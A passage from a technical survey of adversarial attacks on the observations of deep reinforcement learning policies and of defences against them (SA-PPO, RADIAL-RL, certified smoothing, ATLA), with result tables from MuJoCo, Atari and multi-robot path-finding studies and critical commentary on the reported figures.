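- The attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, and a large penalty rules out observations outside B(s).

The theory of MDPs then guarantees that a strongest attacker exists, that it needs no randomness and that the same attacker is strongest from every starting state. None of these guarantees holds for the policy's side of the problem, as the three-state game shows. As with the evader, the reduction fails if the policy keeps learning.

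In their 2021 work, Zhang and colleagues built such an attacker as a neural network and trained it with PPO. The network receives the true state and outputs a change for each component, and the program clips the result to the budget. The attacker doesn't need the policy's gradients because it learns from the rewards that follow its perturbations.

Such an attacker can also defeat a policy that doesn't use a neural network. In one demonstration, the policy was a lookup table for a grid of squares with a goal and several traps, and the attacker could report any neighbouring square in place of the true one. The policy reached the goal when there was no attacker, but a trained attacker repeatedly steered it into a trap. The table stored the policy exactly, so the policy failed because it acted on false observations.

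### Losses of undefended policies

The next table shows how each attack affected the PPO policies from the earlier random-noise results. The critic attack uses PPO's own value function. The snooping attack trains an imitator on 100 episodes of the policy's observations and actions, computes perturbations that fool the imitator, and applies them to the real policy. All attacks on a given task have the same budget.

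| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167 | 4472 | 5687 | 7117 |
| Uniform noise | 2101 | 3007 | 5261 | 5486 |
| Critic | 1464 | 3424 | 4934 | 5761 |
| Snooping | 2234 | 2786 | 3668 | 1637 |
| MAD | 1410 | 2869 | 1759 | 1836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1336 | 268 | 489 |
| Trained attacker | 636 | 1086 | −872 | −660 |

The trained attacker was the strongest on every task. On Ant, noise reduced the policy's return by only 7 per cent, but an attacker with the same budget reduced it by 115 per cent. On HalfCheetah, noise reduced the return by 23 per cent and the attacker by 109 per cent.

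The critic attack did less harm than plain noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, probably because it searches for observations that look bad rather than for harmful actions. Surviving a badly aimed attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is robust. Snooping did about as much damage as MAD on two tasks, without access to the policy's network. The Hopper figure for snooping may be an error, since the same mean and spread also appear for the LSTM policy.

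The contrast between noise and attack was even sharper on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure whose observation contains 376 numbers. Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a PPO policy on it with ε = 0.075. The policy's return was 5,271 without perturbation and 5,648 with uniform noise, a difference well within the spread between episodes. An attack combining RS and MAD reduced the return to 884. This fits the argument that a large number of inputs strengthens attacks more than it strengthens noise, although a single policy cannot establish it.

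The negative returns in Ant and HalfCheetah reflect backward movement. The reward in both tasks is mainly forward speed, so a robot that merely stops earns close to nothing. The RS attack had roughly this effect. The small penalty on large torques could in principle also make the total negative, but Zhang and colleagues show images of the robots travelling backwards. The attacker controls the motors only indirectly, by finding false readings to which the policy responds with the right torques at the right moments for a backward gait.

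In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so the attacker's best strategy is probably to make the robot fall early. Hopper's returns had a standard deviation of 9 under the trained attacker, compared with more than 500 without an attack, so the robot must have failed in much the same way every time.

Memory alone gave little protection. Under the worst attack found, the LSTM policies from the noise comparison fell to 784 on Hopper, 1,259 on Walker2d, −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah, where the memoryless policy had done slightly better. Training had not rewarded the LSTM policies for discounting unreliable observations.

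The true worst-case reward may be even lower, because a neural network attacker trained with PPO may miss the theoretical optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their attacker. For each policy, they trained between 100 and 200 attackers with different settings and reported the lowest reward. Even so, the RS attack was stronger against the LSTM policy on Walker2d, reducing its reward to 1,259, compared with 1,523 for the trained attacker.

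### Larger inputs and fewer attacks

A trained attacker has to output as many numbers as the observation contains. That is 11 for Hopper, but a whole image at every step for a video game, which makes learning very slow. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with PA-AD, a method that splits the attack into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the policy's action probabilities should change. An "actor" then uses the policy's gradients to find the permitted image that pushes the probabilities furthest in that direction. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director chooses among directions in a space of at most 18 numbers instead of thousands.

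Splitting the attack between a director and an actor need not weaken it. Changing the observation affects the game only through the policy's action probabilities, so two altered observations that produce the same probabilities are equally harmful. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes the probabilities as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. A director that tries all directions can therefore find an optimal attack, provided that the actor solves its part exactly. In their experiments on Atari and MuJoCo tasks, PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks.

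Planning helps an attacker because the most harmful route can begin with steps that look harmless. In a maze, for example, a short-sighted attacker blocks the player's best action at every turn, while an attacker that plans ahead can let the player walk towards a trap and interfere only at the last junction.

An attacker may therefore not need to interfere all the time. In a chase, the pursuer has time to correct an error made while the evader is far away, but may not have time to correct one made just before contact. In 2017, Lin and colleagues attacked only a subset of time steps. They also used a model that predicts future frames to lure the policy towards a chosen state.

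*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks of both kinds with its own method, AAT. AAT uses a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to generate each perturbation from the recent states, actions and perturbations over several time spans. It learns from recorded attacks and favours perturbations that reduced later reward more than the usual perturbation did in the same situation. The table shows average scores in the Atari game Breakout, rounded to whole points. An attacker with "full access" knows the policy's network, while one with "no access" trains a substitute policy and attacks that instead. Skip and S-T attack only selected time steps.

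| Attack | DQN, full access | PPO, full access | DQN, no access | PPO, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| Skip | 31 | 38 | 88 | 95 |
| S-T | 58 | 44 | 68 | 69 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| AAT | 7 | 7 | 28 | 20 |

When the attacker had full access to the policies, the two selective attacks left them with 9 to 16 per cent of their score. In the results from He and colleagues, Skip was slightly more effective than FGSM against three of the four policies, although they describe it as less effective. Without access, every attack was weaker, because perturbations that fool the substitute policy do not always fool the original.

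PA-AD's result is puzzling because an attack that had found the optimum could not lose to a single gradient step with the same budget. He and colleagues attribute its weakness to its ignoring its own earlier perturbations. However, the strongest attacker against a fixed memoryless policy needs only the current state, so knowledge of the past cannot raise the maximum damage. That knowledge can matter if the policy receives several recent frames together and the attacker can alter each frame only once, because old perturbations then remain in the input. Otherwise AAT's advantage must come from easier learning, and PA-AD's training probably stopped short of its optimum. He and colleagues report that AAT's average lead over earlier attacks trained on reward was about 3 per cent across their experiments, far less than the Breakout scores suggest.

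### Perturbations that agree with the past

An attack can stay within a small budget and still be noticeable. Suppose a pursuer receives 20 readings a second and the attacker may shift the evader's position by up to 10 centimetres. If one reading is 10 centimetres too far left and the next is 10 centimetres too far right, the evader seems to have jumped 20 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. That implies 4 metres per second of extra speed, more than the top speed of 2.5 metres per second in the simulated chases described earlier. A pursuer that compares consecutive readings could reject such a jump, even though each reading is within the budget.

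Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the pixel budget with requirements on the whole sequence of images. Their attack, called SHIFT, aims to satisfy these conditions:

- Each false image is realistic, which means close to some image that the game could really produce.
- It shows a different situation from the true one.
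- It agrees with the past, in that it could follow from the last few images the policy received.

An optional further condition keeps the false images close to the true ones, in case the policy has another source of information.

SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random pixels into an image by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker trains it on undisturbed play to generate the next image from the preceding ones. During the attack, the policy's own Q function steers each step towards images that provoke harmful actions, and a second network steers it away from images that look unnatural.

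In a driving simulator, one version of the attack removes the pedestrians from the car's view of a crossing and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Another version shows the car an imaginary drive in which it has already passed the crossing. A PGD attack with a limit of 15/255 per pixel covers the image with visible noise but leaves the pedestrians in place.

Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT cut returns by more than half in various environments, even against the best available defences. They also report that its images look more natural than those of earlier attacks. One measure behind this claim is the error of a network trained to recognize normal images. SHIFT uses such a network to guide its own output, so a good result on that measure is partly a consequence of its design.

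In the pedestrian example, a slightly noisy image still contains the pedestrians, so training could remove most of the loss by teaching the policy to brake for them. If the attacker erases them from every image, training can't remove part of the loss because the information is gone. Unlike a small budget on pixels, even a small budget on physical readings hides some information. If a position reading may be wrong by 10 centimetres, the true position could be anywhere within 10 centimetres of it.

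### What the attackers need

For all these attacks except random noise, the attacker must be able to see the true observation and replace it before it reaches the policy. The attacks differ widely in what else they require.

| Attack | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, MAD | The policy's network |
| Critic | The network and the value function from its training |
| Robust Sarsa | The network, and recorded play with rewards |
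| Snooping | Recorded observations and actions |
| Trained attacker | Many practice episodes against the policy, with rewards |
| PA-AD | The network and many practice episodes |
| AAT without access | An undisturbed copy of the game, to train a substitute policy |
| SHIFT | The network, its Q function, any defences, and an undisturbed copy of the game |

The trained attacker counts as a "black-box" attack because it does not use the policy's internals, but it must still be trained against the policy. A designer can easily arrange this in simulation, but an opponent in a real contest would need a copy of the policy, or an imitator or substitute for it. The walking robots' losses therefore describe a worst case for testing more than a likely event in the field.

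The usual budget also describes most real sensors poorly. For the walking robots, ε applies to normalized readings, so it is presumably a fraction of each reading's normal spread. If a joint angle typically varies by 0.5 radians, ε = 0.15 permits an error of 0.075 radians, or about 4 degrees. A working joint sensor is usually much more accurate than that, so errors this large would suggest a fault or tampering.

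The attacker may also alter every reading at every step, each by a different amount. That is plausible for someone who controls the data link between the sensors and the policy, and Zhang and colleagues list such interception among the threats they consider. Someone who fakes a GPS signal, however, can make the reported position wrong by many metres while the wheel sensors and the gyroscope remain correct. The usual budget lets this attacker alter too many readings and sets too low a limit on the size of the error. The set B(s) could describe the GPS case equally well, since the SA-MDP does not require the same limit for every component.

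## Training policies to respond smoothly to small changes in input

False observations can do harm only by changing a policy's actions, so one family of training methods penalizes the policy when small changes in its input cause large changes in its actions.

### A bound on the damage

The bound of Zhang and colleagues on the loss under attack, Theorem 5 in their 2020 paper, measures the attacker's influence by the total variation distance D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. Suppose a pursuer turns left with probability 0.70 when it observes the true state and 0.69 when it observes a false one, and otherwise turns right. The distance is then 0.01. According to the theorem, the strongest attacker lowers the expected return from any starting state by at most

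α · max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, so a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of about 198 on the loss. But the return in such a game always lies between 0 and 100, so no loss can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.005.

A direct argument gives a better bound for this case. As long as the policy takes the same actions with and without the attack, it passes through the same states and earns the same rewards. At each step, the attack changes the action with a probability of at most 0.01. The resulting loss is at most 50 of the 100 points if one wrong action ends all reward, and at most 1 point if a wrong action only loses that step's reward. The loss depends heavily on how well the player can recover from a mistake, which the theorem's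 bound doesn't reflect.

### From the bound to a penalty

The theorem's practical use is to suggest what to penalize. PPO draws continuous actions from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, for which D_TV is awkward to compute. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, using the inequality

D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2)

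If Σ is the same for every state, the KL divergence depends only on how far the mean action moves. The theorem also refers to the worst of all states, which a program cannot search, so the penalty adds up the states that the policy visits in training:

½ Σₛ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

SA-PPO adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight κ, to PPO's usual training loss. The MAD attack maximizes the same expression, so SA-PPO in effect trains against MAD. A good result against MAD is therefore weak evidence of general robustness. On Hopper, an SA-PPO policy averaged a return of 2652 under MAD but only 1076 under a trained attacker with the same budget.

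DQN needs a different penalty because it always takes the action with the highest estimate. The total variation distance is then 0 if the attack leaves this action unchanged and 1 if it doesn't, which gives the training nothing to improve gradually. Let a* be the best action on the true observation. SA-DQN uses the penalty

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The term in square brackets is positive if the attacker can make another action overtake a*. Once a* leads by at least the small margin c on every permitted observation, lowering the term further brings no benefit.

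### Finding the worst input

Both penalties contain a maximum over all permitted observations, which training has to re-estimate as the network changes. It can do this by gradient search, which works like the PGD and MAD attacks. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues run ten steps and add random noise to each. The search may stop at a local maximum, in which case training leaves a worse observation unpenalized.

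Convex relaxation computes an upper bound on the maximum change in the action, which proves that no permitted observation can change the action by more than that amount. It does this by replacing the network's non-linear units with simpler constraints that contain all their possible outputs. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

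These intervals are often too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, between 0 and 0.2, and the network outputs their difference. The output is always 0, but the interval method treats the neurons separately and reports a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Training then suppresses reactions that could never occur. Zhang and colleagues use a relaxation that gives tighter intervals but takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

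On one graphics card, DQN took about 15 hours to train on an Atari game, SA-DQN with gradient search about 40, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation about 50. In all these methods, the budget starts at zero and rises to its full value during training, which for SA-PPO takes the first three quarters of the run.

### Gains and costs on walking robots

Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested SA-PPO with convex relaxation against the same attacks as the undefended PPO policies. The last column below shows how much of PPO's loss under attack SA-PPO recovered.

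| Task | Natural return, PPO | Natural return, SA-PPO | Worst-found return, PPO | Worst-found return, SA-PPO | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 3705 | 636 | 1076 | 17% |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 4487 | 1086 | 2908 | 54% |
| Ant | 5687 | 4292 | −872 | 2511 | 52% |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 3632 | −660 | 3028 | 47% |

On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO cut the natural return by almost half. The resulting policy is slow but steady, with a return between 3028 and 3632 under every attack. Under uniform noise it earned 3619, while plain, undefended PPO earned 5486, which makes plain PPO the better choice here for someone who expects only random errors. If each episode has either no attack or the worst one found, SA-PPO earns more on average only if attacks occur in at least 49 per cent of episodes on HalfCheetah, or 29 per cent on Ant.

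Hopper's natural return rose by 17 per cent. The standard deviation between episodes fell from 542 to 2, probably because the new policy stopped falling over, as the old one must have done occasionally. The gain was larger on Humanoid, which is hard to train. In the 2020 experiments, SA-PPO with gradient search raised Humanoid's natural return from 5271 to 6624 and its worst-found return from 884 to 6074. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Humanoid training at least 15 times with each method, and SA-PPO consistently did better.

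They also applied the penalty to DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions. On Ant, the penalty raised DDPG's natural return from 1487 to 2254 and its worst-found return from 142 to 1820, whereas it had lowered PPO's natural return. Without the penalty, DDPG had learned the task poorly and PPO had learned it well. Smoothing seems to raise natural return where ordinary training leaves an erratic policy, and to lower it where ordinary training has found fast, precise movements.

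The upper bound from convex relaxation did not reliably produce better walking policies than gradient search. SA-PPO's lowest return found was worse with the bound than with gradient search on Humanoid (4690), Hopper and Walker2d. Loose bounds may have caused too much smoothing.

On Atari games, convex relaxation did better. The scores below are for a budget of 1/255 per pixel, and the number after each slash is the score under a ten-step PGD attack.

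| Game | DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 34 / 24 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1308 / 56 | 1245 / 1006 | 1235 / 1232 |

The attack no longer meaningfully lowered the scores in the last column, and fifty PGD steps did no more damage than ten. Smoothness training reduced the natural score by 12 per cent in Freeway and 6 per cent in BankHeist. At this budget, it can therefore remove nearly all the loss caused by the attack, unless a stronger attack exists.

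### Where more smoothing stops helping

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO policies on Hopper with increasing penalty weights κ to test whether more smoothing would help. None reached the worst-found return of a policy trained against a learned attacker. At the largest weight, κ = 1, the natural return was only 1436, compared with 3705 for the SA-PPO policy in the table.

The robot with a single number as its state suggests a reason. If its push is k times the reading, an attacker who can shift each reading by up to ε can change the push by at most kε, so a smoothness penalty favours a small k. The attacker's best strategy is to shift every reading in the same direction, like the constant offset considered earlier. For k between 0.1 and 1.1, the robot then moves towards a lasting deviation of kε/(k − 0.1).

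| k | Largest change in the push | Lasting deviation under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1ε | 1.1ε |
| 0.5 | 0.5ε | 1.25ε |
| 0.19 | 0.19ε | 2.1ε |
| 0.11 | 0.11ε | 11ε |

Smoothing makes this robot more vulnerable from the start, and below k = 0.1 the deviation grows without limit. Hopper must also react firmly to small changes in its posture, so strong smoothing probably weakens its balance in the same way.

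SA-PPO can still help because a neural network usually reacts to many small input changes in ways that serve no purpose. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such flaws in the network from weaknesses in the policy itself. The lookup table that a trained attacker steered into a trap had no network, so smoothing would not have addressed its failure. A moderate smoothing penalty mainly removes useless reactions, whereas a large one also suppresses reactions the task requires.

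### Penalties that take the consequences into account

SA-PPO and SA-DQN penalize a change of action even when the change is harmless. For example, a driver who can pass an obstacle on either side needs protection against hitting it, but not against switching sides.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, build this distinction into a method called RADIAL-RL. Its version for DQN uses interval bounds on the estimated value of each action. For the action a that the policy took and every alternative y, the penalty is the product of two factors:

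- The value gap is Q(s, a) − Q(s, y), or zero if y is at least as good as a.
- The overlap is the highest possible value of y minus the lowest possible value of a, plus half the value gap as a safety margin, or zero if this sum is negative.

Suppose action a is worth 10 but could appear to be worth as little as 7. A harmless alternative is worth 9.9 and could appear to be worth 12. Its overlap is 5.05, but the value gap is 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.5. A disastrous alternative is worth 2 and could appear to be worth 5. Its overlap is 2, all from the safety margin, but the gap of 8 raises the penalty to 16. With the same bounds, SA-DQN would concentrate on the harmless alternative because it is closest to overtaking a.

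This version doesn't work for continuous actions. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the training loss under attack. They use the lowest probability the attacker could make the policy give to an action that turned out better than expected, and the highest for one that turned out worse. Minimizing the bound makes it harder for an attacker to push the policy away from good actions or toward bad ones. They report that RADIAL-RL outperformed SA-DQN under attacks of various strengths and needed between a tenth and a half as much computation to train. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on the version for DQN and also uses the overlap penalty rather than the upper bound, because the penalty performed better.

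RADIAL-RL still evaluates each change of action using value estimates that assume the policy receives correct observations afterwards. WocaR-RL, which Yongyuan Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates the policy's return if the attack continued. At each future step, it uses output bounds to determine which actions the attacker could provoke and assumes the worst of them. Training then aims for both a high value under this assumption and a high return without attacks. It also smooths the policy most in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

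In a 2024 paper, Haoran Li and colleagues question whether natural and attacked return have to conflict. If the best action is the same for every permitted observation of a state, the policy that is best without an attacker is also best with one, and only training errors leave it vulnerable. DQN usually minimizes the average error in the Bellman equation, which can leave large errors in rare situations that an attacker could exploit. Their method, CAR-DQN, instead aims to reduce the largest error, known as the Bellman infinity-error.

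The assumption that the best action stays the same under small changes in input is plausible for Pong when the attacker can change each pixel by at most one brightness level. It fails in the three-state game, where the attacker can show the policy any state and the best action differs between states. It also fails for most tasks with continuous actions, since the best torque usually changes a little with every change in posture.

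### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated budget, but what it guarantees may be very limited.

SA-DQN certifies one action in one state at a time. If the upper bound from convex relaxation shows that no other action can overtake a*, the action the policy chooses without an attack, then an attack within the budget cannot change that choice. In the 50 test episodes of Pong, every action was certified at a budget of 1/255 per pixel. The attacker therefore couldn't change the first action or the state that followed, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. This guarantees the final score too, but only for the starting positions in the test.

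A single uncertified action breaks this chain. In BankHeist, 98.4 per cent of actions had a certificate. If uncertified actions occurred independently, only one in five runs of 100 actions would have none. Finding the worst possible score would require following every action that the attacker could provoke at each uncertified step. With two possible actions at each of 50 such steps, that means about 10¹⁵ games. In RoadRunner, only 47.5 per cent of actions had a certificate, yet PGD didn't reduce the score. Either the bounds were too loose, the attack was too weak, or the changes of action did no harm.

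Oikarinen and colleagues use a test called Greedy Worst-Case Reward to avoid searching the rapidly growing number of possible games. At every step, it lists the actions that the bounds do not rule out, takes the one the policy rates lowest, and continues the game. The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee. It may be too pessimistic because loose bounds can include actions that no attacker could provoke, or too optimistic because always choosing the lowest-rated action can miss a more damaging sequence that begins harmlessly.

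For continuous actions, the output bounds certify only a limit on how much an action can change. Converting this limit into a guarantee about the return requires knowing how such a change affects the game.

Randomized smoothing takes a different approach and needs no bounds on the network's internal values. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the observation many times and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If this action wins with probability p, no perturbation smaller than

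R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.13. R limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. In practice one estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

In 2021 Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi extended this to the return of a whole episode. Their policy receives every observation with added noise. Suppose it reaches a certain return with probability p when there is no attacker. If all the perturbations of an episode together have a Euclidean size of at most B, it still reaches that return with a probability of at least

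Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

With p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, this probability is 0.74. But B has to cover the entire episode. If each of Hopper's 11 readings can change by up to the usual 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps, B is 7.9. The guaranteed probability is then practically zero, and a useful guarantee would require noise far larger than the readings' normal variation.

| Method | What the certificate guarantees | Budget |
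|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | One action stays the same, or the whole score if every action has a certificate | 1/255 per pixel in the Atari tests |
| SA-PPO and SA-DDPG with convex relaxation | The policy's output at one step changes by no more than a stated amount | ε per component |
| Randomized smoothing | The smoothed policy's action at one step stays the same | Euclidean size R at that step |
| Smoothing with certified returns | The noisy policy reaches a given return with a minimum probability | Euclidean size B over the whole episode |

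### Combining attacks and smoothing in path-finding

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines these methods to train one policy that controls four robots on an 8 by 8 grid. Each robot sees the 5 by 5 area around it as 75 binary values that show obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal. Success is the share of robots that reach their goals within 64 steps.

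The basic recipe, Adv-PPO, changes PPO's training in several ways:

- It replaces about 30 per cent of the training observations with attacked ones. The attacks target a frozen copy of the original policy, because attacks that followed the current policy soon made it almost deterministic.
- It adds the SA-PPO penalty, together with a cheaper penalty on reactions to random noise.
- It keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack in validation, instead of the one with the highest natural return.

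A further stage adds MACER, a training term that rewards a large certified radius R. The table gives success rates over 21 test settings, including gradient attacks and several kinds of random noise.

| Policy | No perturbation | Average over settings | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
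| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |

The robust policies kept almost all of their natural performance. Each setting had 30 episodes of four robots, so a single robot accounts for 0.8 points and the differences in the first column are negligible. MACER's own contribution is less clear, because the certified radius hardly changed and the additional training stage also used more attacked observations and encouraged more random actions. Any of these changes could have raised the worst-case success.

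The size of the gain depends on the test. According to Ahmed, plain PPO's 2.5 per cent success rate came from an attack using a single gradient step with ε = 0.20. A ten-step PGD attack with the same budget and five random starts should be stronger, yet plain PPO succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time against it and the full recipe 82.5 per cent. The full recipe's advantage was therefore 75 points under the first attack and 10 under the second. None of the tests used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

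Also, the certificate covers a smoothed version of the policy rather than the one in the success columns, and the smoothed version's success rate without perturbation is only about 65 per cent. For 75 inputs, a radius of 0.141 guarantees protection only up to a budget of 0.016 per input, about a twelfth of the 0.20 used in the attacks. Another variant, which added MACER only after the normal training, had the largest radius, 0.207, but its success rate without perturbation fell to 57.5 per cent.

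The small loss in performance without an attack is less surprising given the form of the observations. Every input is 0 or 1, and the gradient attacks change it by at most 0.30, so rounding each number would restore the exact observation and remove all the loss the attacks cause. HalfCheetah's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so rounding cannot restore them, and a policy that ignores small changes in them also ignores real changes in the robot's movement.

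## Training against a learned attacker, with memory

A smoothness penalty limits how far a false observation can change an action, but it doesn't teach the policy to choose a safer route when its observations may be false. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of a deep valley with two bridges, a short, narrow one that is better in clear weather and a longer, wider one that is better in heavy fog. A policy can learn to take the longer route by training in fog, but if the errors are deliberate, it has to train against an attacker.

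### Why memory helps

The case for such practice is clearest in the grid game of Zhang and colleagues, in which a trained attacker steered a lookup-table policy into traps by reporting its position as a neighbouring square. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while each encounter with a trap gives −1. Zhang and colleagues report a return of minus infinity under attack, which is the undiscounted sum. With their discount factor of 0.9, the return could not fall below −10.

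Zhang and colleagues then froze this attacker and used SARSOP, a planning program for POMDPs, to compute a controller with eight memory states. Each memory state prescribes an action, and the next observation determines which memory state follows. Against the frozen attacker, the controller earned close to the full reward, so it avoided nearly all of the loss the attacker had caused. A new attacker trained against the controller might still find another way to lead it into the traps.

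Freezing the attacker turns the policy's problem into a POMDP. The attacker now shows observation ŝ in state s with a fixed probability ν(ŝ | s), which serves as the observation probability:

p(o = ŝ | s) = ν(ŝ | s)

Memory helps when the attacker makes two states with different best actions look the same. Suppose the attacker reports square 5 whenever the player is in square 4 or square 6, and the player must go up from one and down from the other to reach the goal. A memoryless player cannot choose correctly in both squares, but a player that remembers just stepping out of square 3 knows it is in square 4, because square 3 borders square 4 and not square 6.

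A policy doesn't need memory against a fixed attacker that acts on the world itself rather than on the policy's observations. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the attacker disturbs the robot's motion, but the policy still receives the true state. Once the attacker is fixed, the policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state is enough to choose the best action.

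The grid probably overstates how much memory can help a robot. As in the three-state game, a player whose moves always succeed can reach the goal without using its observations. A walking robot has to keep using its readings to stay upright, even when some of them are false, because small deviations in its motion grow quickly.

### Alternating training

Planning programs such as SARSOP work only on problems far smaller than a walking robot. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the policy an LSTM and trained it by trial and error, in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA):

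1. Create a network for the policy and another for the attacker.
2. Freeze the attacker and let the policy play on the observations that the attacker supplies. Use the recorded observations, actions and rewards to update the policy with PPO.
3. Freeze the policy and play again. Record the true states, the attacker's perturbations and the rewards with their signs reversed, and use them to update the attacker with PPO.
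4. Return to step 2 and continue until the planned number of steps is reached.

In the experiments, each side made one update per turn. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy's updates had to use the false observations, because training on the true states gave worse results.

ATLA can also use the smoothness penalty from SA-PPO. Convex relaxation requires a lot of computation for an LSTM, so ATLA estimates the penalty with a two-step gradient search. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, ATLA trained for 5 million steps and plain PPO for 2 million. According to Zhang and colleagues, longer training slightly raised plain PPO's natural return at best and made no difference under strong attacks, so the extra steps alone are unlikely to explain ATLA's advantage.

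### Cycling and overfitting

Alternating training can cycle, as it does in the three-state game if each side switches completely to its best reply. The player starts with the policy that is best without an attacker, which is to move when it observes S1 and stay when it observes S2 or S3.

| Turn | New rule | Player's return |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Shows S2 in S1, and S1 in S2 and S3 | 0 |
| Player | Moves on seeing S2, stays on seeing S1 | 100 |
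| Attacker | Shows S1 in S1, and S2 in S2 and S3 | 0 |
| Player | Moves on seeing S1, stays on seeing S2 | 100 |

The last row restores the starting policy, so the cycle repeats forever. After each of its turns the player seems perfect, but the next attacker reduces its return to zero. A player that ignored the observations and tossed a coin would earn 50 against both attackers. ATLA's small updates prevent such complete reversals, but they can still circle a good policy without reaching it.

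Zhang and colleagues report that training reliably converged on all four walking tasks, but robustness rose unevenly. On Walker2d, the return under the robust Sarsa attack was 1744 after 40 per cent of training, 739 after 60 per cent and 3239 at the end. On Hopper, it peaked at 3181 after 80 per cent and finished at 2244. Cycling or the ordinary randomness of training could cause such swings.

A policy can also learn to withstand one attacker but remain vulnerable to others. An earlier method by Anay Pattanaik and colleagues trains the policy against a critic attack. On Hopper, the policy earned 2681 under that attack, almost as much as the 2755 it earned without one. A trained attacker cut its return to 291, less than half of the 636 that plain PPO earned under the same kind of attack.

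### How much of the loss ATLA recovered

The share of the loss that a defence recovers can be measured against plain PPO:

share recovered = (worst-found return with the defence − worst-found return of PPO) / (natural return of PPO − worst-found return of PPO)

For ATLA with memory and smoothing on HalfCheetah, this share is (4806 + 660)/(7117 + 660), or about 70 per cent. The table applies the formula to the worst-found returns that Zhang and colleagues published. A negative share means the policy did worse under attack than plain PPO.

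| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 6% | 5% | 5% | −3% |
| Critic attack | −14% | −10% | 3% | 14% |
| Smoothing only (SA-PPO) | 17% | 54% | 52% | 47% |
| ATLA without memory | 13% | 33% | 14% | 36% |
| ATLA with memory | 23% | 63% | 24% | 40% |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 45% | 64% | 71% | 70% |

Adding memory to ATLA helped on every task, most of all on Walker2d, where the share rose from 33 to 63 per cent. Without adversarial training, memory did not help reliably. This fits the POMDP argument, since an LSTM can learn to compare readings over time only if training makes the latest reading unreliable.

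ATLA without memory recovered less than smoothing did on all four tasks. The figures Zhang and colleagues report contradict their statement that it outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, adding smoothing to ATLA with memory raised the recovered share from 24 to 71 per cent. Smoothing may matter most there because Ant has by far the most inputs of the four. No experiment combined memory and smoothing without training against an attacker, so the results do not show how much of the final result depends on ATLA itself.

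The full combination reduced natural return less than smoothing alone did on Ant and HalfCheetah. Compared with plain PPO, its natural return was 14 per cent lower on Walker2d, 13 per cent lower on HalfCheetah, 6 per cent lower on Ant and 4 per cent higher on Hopper. Under uniform noise with the same maximum size as the attacks, it earned more than plain PPO on every task, including HalfCheetah (6164 to 5486), where SA-PPO had earned less. Training against an attacker therefore also helped against ordinary noise.

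### A stronger attacker

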